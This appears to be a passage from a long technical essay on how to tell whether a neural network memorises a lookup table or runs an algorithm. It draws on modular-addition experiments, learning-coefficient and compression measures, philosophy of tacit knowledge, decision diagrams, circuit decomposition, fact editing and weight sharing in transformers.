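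*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) compares ReLU units with units that output the sine of their weighted sum, in networks that add m numbers modulo p. Two sine units are enough for any fixed m. One construction turns the total S into the angle 2πS/p, so that every p steps go once around a circle. One unit gives the sine of this angle and the other, shifted by a quarter turn, gives its cosine. The output weights combine these into the score cos(2π(S − c)/p) for each possible answer c, which is highest when c is the remainder of S divided by p. If the units may also add constants, the same two units work for every m.

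ReLU networks without such constants need at least (m − p)/(p + 2) hidden units. For p = 113, that is at least eight units for a thousand numbers and 86 for ten thousand. The network needs more units as m grows because the remainder drops back to zero each time the total passes another multiple of p, and a ReLU unit bends only once, while a sine repeats forever. In the usual case of two numbers, the formula is negative and so sets no minimum, which is consistent with the three-unit network above. Huang and Li also prove that no ReLU network of this kind can handle two values of m that leave different remainders modulo p.

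For long sums, one network has very few hidden units and the other has many, although both give the same answers and neither has to be a table. The smaller network has so few partly because its designer built periodicity into the units.

A network with sine units can also store a large table in very few parameters. Huang and Li cite a classic example, a rule with a single parameter, a, that labels each whole number x by whether sin(ax) is positive or negative. For any k, there are k whole numbers that this rule can label in all 2^k possible ways as a varies. One parameter can therefore replace a table of any length. But a must have enough digits to encode all the labels, so the number of bits grows with the table even though the parameter count stays at one.

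### Compressing a trained network

DeMoss and colleagues use compression to measure how much of a network matters to its answers, which its raw size may not show. They round the network's weights and replace its weight matrices with simpler ones, as far as they can without changing its error on the training data by more than a set amount. Then they compress the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The size of the compressed file is an upper limit on how much information the network needs.

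A lookup table removes all uncertainty about the data, but when the answers are arbitrary, describing the table takes exactly as many bits as the uncertainty it removes, so there is no net compression. A network that uses a pattern should compress further than the table.

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on four operations modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the input pairs. In networks trained with regularisation, which favours simpler weights, the compressed size rose while they memorised the training pairs and fell as they began to answer new pairs correctly. Networks trained without it never got the new pairs right, and their compressed size stayed high. The number of parameters was constant throughout, so it could not reveal the change from memorising to answering new pairs.

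The result depends on how well the weights are compressed. When DeMoss and colleagues ran the file-compression program on the original weights, the compressed size hardly changed during training, because most of the file was random digits left over from the start of training. With rounding alone, the rise and fall appeared in some networks but not in others trained on addition and subtraction.

This makes compression one-sided evidence. If someone compresses a network for p = 113 to well under 87,000 bits and it still answers every pair correctly, it cannot be storing arbitrary answers. If the file stays large, the network may hold a table, or the compressor may have missed a pattern. No program can find the shortest description in every case, so a large file never proves that the compressor missed nothing. The test also needs a reasonably large table. For p = 5, all 25 answers take only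 58 bits, and it would be hard to write any rule in fewer.

### The local learning coefficient

Another measure is how precisely training has to set the weights. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its error is x² + y². The settings with error below some small ε form a disc of area πε. If the error is just x², y can take any value, and the settings with error below ε form a strip of width 2√ε. As ε shrinks, the disc shrinks faster than the strip, because two parameters have to be close to zero instead of one.

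In general, the volume of good settings around a trained network shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters, though in more complicated cases it need not be a whole number. Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and averaging the rise in error.

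Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, measured the learning coefficient at a weekend hackathon. For networks that had learned modular addition, the coefficient grew in proportion to the modulus p. For networks that had memorised random tables that gave the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), it grew roughly like p², as the number of entries does. For these random tables, up to p = 25, the coefficient almost equalled the number of answers memorised, apart from a constant. The quadratic fit got worse for larger random tables, which the networks failed to memorise fully. Making the addition networks more than three times larger raised their coefficient only slightly.

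This was promising because it suggested a measure that could reflect stored answers without counting spare parameters. But Panickssery and Vaintrob compared how the coefficient grew with p across many networks. A single network has only one value of p and one coefficient, so we can't tell whether that coefficient is high without comparing it to others.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected the coefficient to compression. They argued that specifying the weights precisely enough to keep the added error below ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits in total. They tested the connection on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. They rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in error within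 a fixed limit. Over long stretches of training, that number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient.

Two ways of measuring effective size therefore agree quite well, even in large models. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the settings of the random search and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for models this large. Their result is also about how much information a model contains, and a language model could need more precise weights because it has learned more facts or because it has learned more rules.

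Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied modular addition in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, using networks whose hidden units square their weighted sums. In 100 training runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the average coefficient rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the training pairs barely changed and accuracy on new pairs climbed. This agrees with the compression results of DeMoss and colleagues, even though the estimate used only training pairs.

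They also derive a formula for the trained network. With K hidden units, and if the solution has no special structure, λ = K(3p − 1)/2. The effective number of parameters is then K(3p − 1), only one per hidden unit fewer than the actual 3pK. In their main experiment, that is 161,792 out of 162,816. Their formula for the earlier memorising phase gives a λ of at most pK/2, about a third of the later value. Going by the formulas alone, λ should rise after memorisation, but in the experiment it fell. The two formulas aren't strictly comparable, though, because the memorising one treats the first layer of weights as frozen and so leaves it out. Cullen and colleagues call the later formula a reference value and note that a solution with fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower λ.

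In their experiments, however, the final coefficient increased in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to add. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that width made little difference. Part of the reason may be that the two groups trained their networks to minimise different measures of error. If Cullen and colleagues are right about their networks, a wide network that adds can have a higher coefficient than a narrow one that has memorised. No fixed value could then separate tables from algorithms, and the coefficient would be useful mainly for comparing networks of the same design, or one network at different points in its training.

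## Do different inputs pass through the same intermediate results?

Philosophers of language faced a version of this problem in debates about grammar. A grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language. Two different grammars can determine exactly the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour fits both. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that one of them could still be the grammar the speaker really has, even if the speaker can't state it. The philosopher W. V. Quine challenged this in 1970. He distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides, and thought that a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. His challenge raises the question of what makes one grammar right if speakers can state neither. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, treats this as a question that any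 account of unstated rules has to answer, including an account of the rules inside a neural network.

### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981, Gareth Evans answered this question using the imaginary language of a hundred sentences described earlier. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) goes through his answer in detail. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), and every sentence joins one predicate to one name. If a names John and F applies to bald people, then Fa means that John is bald.

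One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty axioms, one for each word, and a principle for combining them. Both theories give each sentence the same meaning, so they are extensionally equivalent.

Evans proposed reading each axiom as a claim about a state inside the speaker that causes the speaker's reactions. On this reading, the hundred-axiom theory implies a hundred separate states, while the word-by-word theory implies only twenty. Two of those twenty help cause the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each one helps cause the reactions to ten sentences. The two theories assign the same meanings to the sentences but imply different causes for the speaker's reactions, and an investigator could check which causes are present.

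Martin Davies made this into a general test for any group of inputs whose outputs follow a pattern, such as the ten sentences containing a, which are all about John. The test is whether the system has "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all those transitions from input to output. If it does, the system is causally systematic relative to that pattern.

A system can pass this test for one pattern and fail it for another. The hand-built table network for addition modulo 5 is systematic relative to the pattern "the answer is 2", because the input pairs with that answer share an output score, but it is not systematic relative to "the total is 5 or more". Any mechanism with fewer outputs than inputs must give some different inputs the same output, so sharing is informative only if it occurs before the answer.

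Suppose an injury makes a speaker's state for a behave like the state for b, which names Harry. In the structured speaker, ten sentences change at once, and Fa now means that Harry is bald. The listing speaker has no state for a. An injury to its entry for Fa changes Fa and leaves the other 99 sentences unchanged.

### Learning, forgetting and revising

Nobody can rewire speakers in this way, so Evans looked for evidence in how they acquire and lose the language. A structured speaker who has learned the ten sentences containing F and the ten containing a has heard 19 sentences, because Fa is in both groups. The speaker can work out what every word means from those 19, and so understand the other 81 without having heard them. Someone who learns a list has to learn each of the 81 separately. If a structured speaker stops understanding one sentence through illness or forgetting, they also tend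 to stop understanding the other sentences that share a word with it.

Evans thought that a good account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright objects that we would use facts about learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. Loss is the stronger evidence, though, because it depends on the mechanism the speaker has now, while learning is mainly evidence about the speaker's past. A student could work out the 81 sentences from the words, write all hundred into a list and then forget the words, much as McDermott's rewriting did the program's work in advance.

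A third theory puts the combining principle inside the predicate axioms. Under its axiom for F, F followed by any name is true if the person named is bald. This theory therefore has twenty axioms, while the theory with a separate combining principle has 21. Davies discussed these two theories in a 1987 paper on whether a 5% difference can matter. Wright had noticed that Evans wrote of twenty states for a theory with 21 axioms. If each state is a disposition to interpret sentences containing a given word, then a speaker with all twenty already knows how to combine words, and the extra axiom describes no further knowledge.

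According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), Davies separates these two theories by how speakers revise what they know. Suppose the community decides that joining a predicate to a name will now deny what it used to assert, so that "Fa" means that John is not bald. A speaker with a separate state for combining names and predicates needs to change only that state, while a speaker whose ten predicates each contain their own instructions for combining needs to change all ten.

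| Revision | A hundred entries | Twenty word states | Twenty word states and a combining state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a now names someone else | 10 changes | 1 change | 1 change |
| Every sentence now denies what it asserted | 100 changes | 10 changes | 1 change |
| Fa alone gets a new meaning | 1 change | An added exception | An added exception |

Davies also turned to revision because loss can mislead. He imagines a speaker whose hundred meanings are stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two kinds of nutrient keep alive. If a nutrient fails, the speaker loses whole groups of sentences that share a name or a predicate, just as a structured speaker would, even though this speaker still has only a list. The supply line is in a sense a causal common factor, but it would keep the cells alive whatever they contained. Davies concludes that a common factor has to be sensitive to the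 information involved, and that revision tests this better than loss does, because no change to the nutrient supply would turn ten sentences about John into ten sentences about Harry.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this is enough, and asks why nobody could invent a nutrient story for revision too. It is easy to invent one in which a clerk looks after the list and, whenever someone corrects one of John's sentences, rewrites the other nine to match. The list would pass the revision test, although the speaker still answers each question by reading a single entry. I think this system has structure in how it updates but still answers as a lookup table. To find out how it answers, an investigator should therefore change a state while it is answering, before any clerk can act.

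Wright has a more basic objection. Even if the evidence shows that one state has a part in every sentence containing a, he asks why we should credit the speaker with an axiom about a, when we could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add a causal hypothesis about what lies behind them. The philosopher Alexander Miller replies that a theory that has to deliver the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state. Their dispute matters for whether speakers have a kind of knowledge, but much less for telling tables from algorithms, because the two speakers differ in the causes behind the meanings, and Wright's alternative still includes a hypothesis about those causes.

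### Merging states that have the same future

The theory of computation has an exact version of this idea for machines that read their input one symbol at a time. Two beginnings of an input are equivalent if adding the same continuation to each always gives the same answer, so the machine doesn't need to record which of the two it read. In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that the smallest machine for a task has exactly one state for each class of equivalent beginnings. A machine with fewer states would reach the same state after two beginnings that aren't equivalent, and would then give a wrong answer for some continuation.

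The parity of eight bits is whether a string of eight zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A lookup table for parity needs 256 rows. One can also arrange the table as a tree that tests the first bit, then the second, and so on. This tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 decision nodes, with the 256 answers at the ends of its branches.

We can merge equivalent nodes from the bottom up. The 128 nodes that test the last bit are of only two kinds. If the first seven bits contained an even number of ones, a final 1 leads to "odd" and a final 0 to "even". If they contained an odd number, it is the other way round. So two nodes can replace the 128. The 64 nodes that test the seventh bit then also fall into two kinds, and the same happens at every level up to the second bit. This leaves one node for the first bit and two for each of the other seven, or 15 in total.

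This is a binary decision diagram, made from a tree of yes-or-no tests by merging all nodes that give the same answers for the same remaining bits and removing any test whose outcome makes no difference. Each merged node corresponds to an intermediate result, such as "odd so far, after four bits". Half of all strings, 128 of them, pass through that node. Redirecting the arrows that lead into it to the node for "even so far" makes all 128 answers wrong. In the original tree, redirecting the arrow into one node at the same depth affects 16 answers, and changing a row of the flat table affects one.

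Only part of the drop from 255 nodes to 15 is specific to parity. There are only 16 possible functions of two bits, so many nodes near the bottom of any eight-bit tree must compute the same function. Counting level by level shows that no function of eight bits needs more than 77 decision nodes, even one with randomly chosen answers. As with Lupanov's circuits, some sharing is possible whatever the function, and only the drop from 77 to 15 reflects the pattern in parity.

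A node also takes more bits to write down than a table entry. Recording which bit a node tests and where its two arrows lead takes about 11 bits here, so the 15 nodes need about 170 bits, against 256 for the table. The saving is modest at this size but grows very quickly with input length. For twenty-bit inputs, a diagram of 39 nodes takes about 590 bits and the table takes more than a million.

In 1986 the computer scientist Randal Bryant proved that if the order of the tests is fixed, every function has exactly one fully merged diagram. Engineers can therefore check whether two circuits compute the same function by reducing both to diagrams and comparing them. The size of the diagram also depends on the function and not on the system that computes it, so a flat table for parity and a program that counts ones have the same 15-node diagram. The diagram shows how much sharing the task allows,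 but an investigator still has to find out whether a particular system's states merge.

Activation patching alone can't show whether different inputs pass through the same intermediate result. Suppose a system adds three numbers modulo 5 by following a tree, with a separate branch for each choice of the first two numbers. Its state after 1 and 4 differs from its state after 2 and 3, but both states lead to the same answer for any third number. Copying the first state into a run that began with 2 and 3 therefore leaves the answer correct, as it would in a system that computed a shared remainder of 0. The difference appears only if an experimenter damages a later step. Changing the tree's stored answer for 1, 4 and 2 doesn't affect its answer for 2, 3 and 2, whereas damaging a step that follows a shared remainder would affect both.

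The merging test reveals very little when only two numbers, a and b, are added modulo 5. After a machine reads a, it must keep the five possible values separate, because adding 0 to each gives five different answers. After it reads b, only the answer remains. The smallest machine therefore has the same six decision points as a tree version of the table, and the only difference is that the tree's 25 endpoints merge into five answers. With three numbers, the test becomes useful because the 25 possible pairs of first two numbers merge into five remainders.

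A network can have shared intermediate results that the smallest machine doesn't need. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks, for example, the hidden units came to vary more with a + b alone, which no diagram of the function could have shown.

### How the order of reading matters

How much merging is possible also depends on the order in which the machine reads its input. An example in Bryant's 1986 paper amounts to checking whether two strings of bits both have a 1 in the same position. Suppose each string has eight bits. If the machine reads them position by position, taking a bit from one string and then the corresponding bit from the other, it needs only 16 decision nodes, because until it finds a shared 1 it doesn't have to store anything about earlier positions. If it reads all of one string first, it has to store that whole string, because any two of the 256 possibilities give different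 answers for some choice of the other string. It then needs 510 decision nodes.

The function is the same in both cases. Someone who knew only the 510-node diagram might decide that the task had little structure, when the diagram was large because of the order in which it read the inputs. This complicates the use of diagrams on neural networks like the ones that add modulo p, which receive a and b together and so have no reading order. An investigator has to choose one, and the result depends partly on that choice.

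In 1991 Bryant proved that, whatever the order of the input bits, the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially, at least in proportion to 2^(n/8). For thousand-bit numbers, that is on the order of 10³⁷ nodes. A circuit that uses the multiplication method taught in school needs only a few million gates for numbers of that size, because its gate count is roughly proportional to n².

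Decision diagrams for multiplication are huge because a diagram reads each bit once and has to keep everything it will need later in one current state. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and a circuit can do this by sending the same bit to many gates and holding many partial results side by side. Many pairs of numbers share these partial results. The method also applies the same operation in several places, which merging ignores. So a huge diagram doesn't show that a system must be using a table, though a small one is good evidence that a compact mechanism exists.

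### Do distributed networks qualify?

Davies doubted that neural networks could pass his test. As Budding explains, he thought that a common factor needs something to trigger it. If all inputs about coffee are to go through one process, their internal representations must share a property that sends them there. A conventional program meets this requirement easily because it uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs. In many neural networks, a concept is spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns share no single property, Davies argued, nothing guarantees a common process, and the network isn't causally systematic.

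The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that this puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables, since neither has common factors in Davies's sense. This grouping seems wrong because a distributed network uses largely the same weights for all its inputs. Schröder proposed a modified account of causal systematicity and connected it with the idea that one physical structure can be the basis of several dispositions. For example, a metal's structure explains why it conducts both heat and electricity. On an account like this, one set of weights could underlie many rules even if no part of the network corresponded to any single rule.

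Schröder's complaint seems right to me, but an amendment along these lines risks including too many cases. The experiments on storage capacity showed that a network can memorise thousands of random answers in the same weights. Its many dispositions would then have one physical basis, but it would still be storing a table. To exclude that case, the amendment would have to distinguish between ways of sharing weights, for instance by whether changing them alters related answers together or unrelated answers haphazardly. Some researchers now look for such sharing in the curvature of a network's training error.

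Wright gives a different reason not to expect a one-to-one match between rules and states. He compares a theory of meaning to a program that would let a device find its way home as pigeons do. Someone could write the program by reasoning alone and then ask how a real bird might embody it. Wright sees no reason to assume in advance that each axiom of the program has its own physical state. If he is right, failing to find a separate state for the name "a" wouldn't show that a speaker has a list.

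### Editing facts in a language model

Budding replies to Davies by weakening the requirement. Instead of sharing an identical property, the inputs in a group need only have similar meanings, be represented in the network by similar lists of numbers, and go through a shared process. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists from their earliest layer onwards. This doesn't guarantee a shared process, since a network can treat inputs with similar lists differently, so Budding's case depends on interventions.

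Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's internal values so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject (here "Tower"). Feed-forward modules are the blocks of hidden units that follow each attention layer. Meng and colleagues suggested that they work like a store of keys and values, with the subject as the key and what the model has learned about it as the value.

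To test this, they calculated a new value for the key "Eiffel Tower" that would make the model output "Rome", and changed the weights of one module to produce that value. If the module held a single common factor, the change should affect every way of asking where the tower is and nothing else. If the model had stored each sentence separately, the change should affect only the sentence they had used. The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that changed the tower's location to Berlin, a model also generated text about walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

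This is the pattern one would expect from Evans's structured speaker, except that some edits did not carry over to a paraphrase and some also affected other facts. Budding suggests that a few edits may have missed the common factor, or that common factors in these networks lack sharp boundaries because the same units take part in several processes. She calls the evidence preliminary, and says that a fact may be spread over several layers.

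Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more serious problem in 2023. They reproduced the causal tracing results, then tried editing other layers and found that this often worked about as well. So a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the place that was changed. This kind of editing searches for a change to the weights that will produce the new answer, and it may install a new common factor that overrides several older memories. The edit's spread to paraphrases does show that they all pass through a place where one change can affect them, but it doesn't show that the original fact was also stored in one place. Disabling a component would test that better than writing in a new fact.

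Even if the edits had worked perfectly, they wouldn't have shown that the model uses an algorithm. A model that stores one item for the Eiffel Tower, another for the Brandenburg Gate and so on has a table with a separate entry for each landmark. This may well be a flat table of facts, though not of sentences, since different sentences about a landmark share an entry. We would expect such a table because no rule gives a landmark's city from its name. Evans's structured speaker also has tables, one of ten names and one of ten predicates, but it can also combine any name with any predicate.

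## Is the same subroutine used in many places?

Evans's structured speaker joins a name to a predicate in the same way in all hundred sentences, even in pairs of sentences with no word in common. Those sentences share an operation rather than a value. A subroutine is an operation that a mechanism can apply at several places, or to several arguments, within one computation. A mechanism can share values without sharing operations. The merged diagram for the parity of eight bits shares values such as "odd so far", but it has a separate pair of nodes for each bit after the first. Each of these seven pairs leaves the running parity alone if its bit is 0 and switches it if its bit is 1. A program could store that step once and run it for each of the eight bits.

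### Adding column by column

School addition replaces the 10²⁰ stored sums of two ten-digit numbers with a table of 200 rows. Each row gives the digit to write down and the carry to pass on for one pair of digits and one incoming carry (0 or 1).

Adding 707 and 505 starts in the ones column, where the table's row for 7, 5 and no carry gives 2 and a carry of 1. In the tens column, the row for 0, 0 and a carry of 1 gives 1 and no carry. The hundreds column uses the row for 7, 5 and no carry again, giving 2 and a carry of 1, so the sum is 1212. For ten-digit numbers, the procedure uses the same table ten times.

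Apart from passing the carry along, all of this is table lookup. As with Levesque's Book C, the way the lookups fit together makes it an algorithm. Each lookup gives a digit and a carry, and the carry helps select the row for the next lookup.

Someone could also cut the numbers into larger or smaller pieces:

| Size of each piece | Rows in the table | Lookups per sum |
|---|---|---|
| One binary digit | 8 | 34 |
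| One decimal digit | 200 | 10 |
| Two decimal digits | 20,000 | 5 |
| Five decimal digits | 20 billion | 2 |
| Ten decimal digits | 10²⁰ | 1 |

The last row is the flat table, which has no incoming carry. Any exact dividing line would be arbitrary, as with McDermott's rewriting, but the mechanism with 20 billion rows and two lookups is clearly closer to a table than the one with eight rows.

### Splitting a large table into small ones

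Circuit designers have a method for finding small tables inside a large one. In 1957 Robert Ashenhurst gave a test for whether a group of inputs affects the output only through a single intermediate bit. As Kalla describes it in *Functional Decomposition*, the designer divides the inputs of a function F into two groups, A and B, and looks for functions G and H such that F = H(A, G(B)).

One of Kalla's examples has four input bits, w, x, y and z. If w and z are equal, the output is the opposite of x, and if they differ, the output is y. The test arranges the 16 answers in a grid, with one group of inputs along the top and the other down the side:

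| x, y \ w, z | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The grid has only two distinct columns, so one bit is enough to record which kind of column w and z select. A four-row table can compute that bit, and an eight-row table can combine it with x and y, for a total of 12 rows instead of 16. If w and x go along the top instead, all four columns are different, so one bit is no longer enough.

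Each column lists the answers for every setting of the remaining inputs, so merging identical columns is the same reasoning as merging states that have the same future. In decimal addition, this finds the carry. If a table has the 100 pairs of units digits along the top and all combinations of the other digits down the side, and each cell holds the answer without its units digit, there are only two distinct columns, one for pairs that carry and one for pairs that don't.

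Allen Curtis extended the test to grids with more than two distinct columns. Two bits can distinguish up to four kinds of column, and three bits up to eight. *Decomposed Function Cardinality of Selected Logistic Functions* (Taylor, 1992) contains a good example. The logistic map turns a number x between 0 and 1 into μx(1 − x), and applying it repeatedly produces a sequence. For μ = 3.8, the sequence is chaotic. Taylor wrote 1 for each number above 0.5 and 0 for the others, and treated 256 successive terms as the answers of a function of eight bits.

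At this value of μ, a 0 never follows another 0, so only eight of the 16 possible runs of four terms can occur, and three bits are enough to name a run. Taylor's program replaced the table of 256 rows with four smaller tables that total 224 rows. Three of them have 64 rows, and each gives one bit of the run's name. The fourth has 32 rows, and it takes the name and a position within the run and returns the term. At μ = 3.9, where a 0 can follow a 0, the program found no saving.

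A function's decomposed function cardinality is the smallest total of any such decomposition. Timothy Ross and colleagues in the Pattern Theory project at the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory proposed it as a general measure of pattern in 1991, after decomposing more than a thousand functions. Goldman (1994), in *Pattern Theoretic Knowledge Discovery*, calls the undecomposed form "essentially a lookup table" and reports that functions with a low total are easy to learn from few examples. The project's program needed only seven examples to identify a function of eight bits that reverses the fourth bit.

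The measure has the same limitation as a decision diagram, since it describes the function and not the system that computes it. It also takes a lot of computation. Ross (1992), in *Decomposition Strategy for the Function Learning and Synthesis Hotbed*, counts 3ⁿ ways to arrange n inputs, since each can go along the top, down the side or in both places. For the 14 input bits of addition modulo 113, that is 4.8 million arrangements, before any of the resulting pieces are split again.

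*A Survey of Literature on Function Decomposition* (Perkowski and Grygiel, 1995) defines a decomposed circuit's total size as a sum over all its blocks, so a block that occurs seven times counts seven times. For example, parity of eight bits splits into seven identical four-row tables, each comparing two bits, for a total of 28. Counting the repeated table once would give 4. A low total therefore shows that groups of inputs interact through a few intermediate bits, but not that any operation recurs.

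### Repeated pieces in a hardware table

Engineers who compress lookup tables look for repeated pieces. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (Khataei and Bazargan, 2026) describes a tool that splits a table into sub-tables. For each sub-table, it stores the lowest value separately and replaces the entries with their differences from that value. When several sub-tables of differences are identical, or can be produced by shifting the binary digits of one of them to the right, the tool stores only that one and records where to reuse it and how far to shift it. The chip rebuilds each original entry exactly with a few small lookups, a shift and an addition.

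For tables with 12-bit inputs, the tool saved 80% of the space on average for curved functions and 94% for multiplication by a constant. Multiplication compresses so well because a product can be computed in parts. If x = 64h + l, then cx = 64ch + cl, so a table of 64 values for h and another of 64 values for l can replace all 4,096 entries. Long multiplication works the same way, with ten in place of 64. A good enough compressor can therefore turn a lookup table into what most people would call an algorithm, without changing any answers.

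### Do trained networks reuse a module?

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether a network learns a single copy of a function that its task requires twice. They trained networks to take four numbers below 100 and output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. They used feedforward networks, which pass values straight from layer to layer, and LSTMs, which work over several time steps and keep a memory between them. A feedforward network can't put two sums through one adder at once, so they gave it one pair at a time.

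After training, they froze the weights and searched for a mask, a choice of which weights to keep, that preserved a + b with as few weights as possible. Then they removed those weights from the full network. If one adder computed both sums, accuracy should have fallen on both. Accuracy on a + b fell to 20% in the feedforward network and 2% in the LSTM, but accuracy on c + d stayed at 94% and 100%, so the networks had learned addition separately for each sum.

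Csordás and colleagues think the obstacle is routing. To share an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and send each result to the right outputs, but the weights that move the numbers also change how the network represents them. In their experiments, sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same operation. It also depended on spare capacity. When they trained a network on a series of image tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, the tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of unused ones.

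They masked weights rather than hidden units because two operations can pass through the same unit using different weights. But a mask must still keep or remove each weight whole. Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so several components can contribute to one weight. It looks for simple components, few of which are needed for any one input.

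On the double-addition task, a shared adder should appear as one component that both sums need, and two adders as two components. But the method favors fewer components, so it may combine two copies that always work on the same inputs. The number of components may therefore differ from the number of subroutines. The first tests also used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

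### The same weights at every position

Transformers have one kind of reuse by design, because they run the same weights at every position in the input. This matters for interpreting an experiment in which *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) trained a small transformer on five-digit addition, then disabled all its attention heads at one position at a time. In the later part of the sequence, this mainly damaged the answer digit the network was about to produce.

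Each column has its own stream of values, so in one sense each has a separate mechanism, but the columns can still share attention heads. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) breaks down a similar network and lists the same two heads computing the digit sum at five successive positions, while a third head brings in information about carries. Disabling the two digit-sum heads at one position would affect one digit and tests whether the columns share a value, while changing those heads' weights would affect all five digits and tests whether the columns share an operation.

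A transformer uses the same weights at every position, even if it has memorised its answers, and those weights can do different things at different positions. *Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) describes Quirke and Barez's result as different algorithms for different digit positions. Some difference is unavoidable because no carry enters the units column. The evidence for a shared subroutine is therefore that particular heads do the same job in several columns, not just that the columns share weights.

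Routing the right digits to each column is also difficult. To compute the tens digit of a sum, a network needs the last two digits of both numbers, which are at positions 1, 2, 22 and 23 in one input format from *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024). According to *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), transformers find it harder to keep track of each digit's place than to do the addition itself. The paper's remedy is to label every digit with its distance from the start of its number, which makes it easier for a network to use the same procedure for every column.

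### Looking up two facts in a row

A subroutine can itself be a table lookup. For example, you can work out when Barack's wife was born by looking up who she is (Michelle) and then looking up when Michelle was born (1964). Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of two-step lookup in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using 2,000 invented entities and 20 facts about each. Those 40,000 facts give about 800,000 two-step questions. A flat table needs an entry for every question, while a mechanism that uses the same table of facts for both steps needs only 40,000 entries.

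Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on some of the two-step questions. They reserved 5% of the facts and used none of these in the two-step training questions. After very long training, the network answered almost all new questions that combined the other facts. It scored zero on questions built from the reserved facts, even after two million training steps.

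They found out why by swapping hidden values between runs. The lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the entity that linked the two facts, such as Michelle. The upper layers then looked up the second fact in their own copy of the facts. That copy included a fact only if some training question had used it as a second step, so the reserved facts were missing. On another task, comparing two entities' ages, the network looked up both facts side by side in the same lower layers, and it succeeded even with reserved facts.

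When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, the network slowly learned to answer two-step questions about the reserved facts too. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with networks that run one stack of layers several times. Four layers run twice learned to combine reserved facts, whereas an ordinary eight-layer transformer never did. The looped networks could also follow longer chains of facts than any in training when run for more passes, though too many passes made the answers worse. This is strong evidence of a reusable step, since repeating a lookup in a flat table of questions would add nothing.

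Sharing the weights is not always enough for a network to reuse a subroutine. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with a second set of 500 entities whose facts never appeared in any two-step training question. A looped network answered only 8.3% of two-step questions about them. After the first pass, Fu and colleagues could read off the correct middle entity almost every time, but the hidden values that represented it were quite unlike the network's normal input for that entity. When the researchers mixed the normal input into those values in roughly equal parts, accuracy rose to nearly 100% with no further training. The network already had the subroutine but was giving it input in the wrong form, as Csordás and colleagues had proposed.

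He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared weights that had already learned to combine old ones. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a two-step question, but not as the second, even when they had the right middle entity. One training scheme also produced a network that answered new two-step questions without the middle entity ever becoming readable in its middle layers. Judged only by its success on these questions, it looked the same as the other networks, but it could not combine facts it learned later with old ones.

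A pass through shared layers doesn't have to correspond to a step of the task. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that each pass updates every position at once, so the number of passes can differ from the number of steps. An investigator who finds a loop in a network's design still has to find out what the loop computes.

### Do identical copies count as sharing?

*ALTA* (2024) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Its addition program moves a pointer along the digits, adding each column and updating the carry. It compiles to 884 rules and needs two more layers than there are digits, so 12 layers for ten-digit numbers. The network then contains the rules once if all the layers share the same weights, or 12 times if each layer has its own. Both versions compute exactly the same intermediate values for every input.

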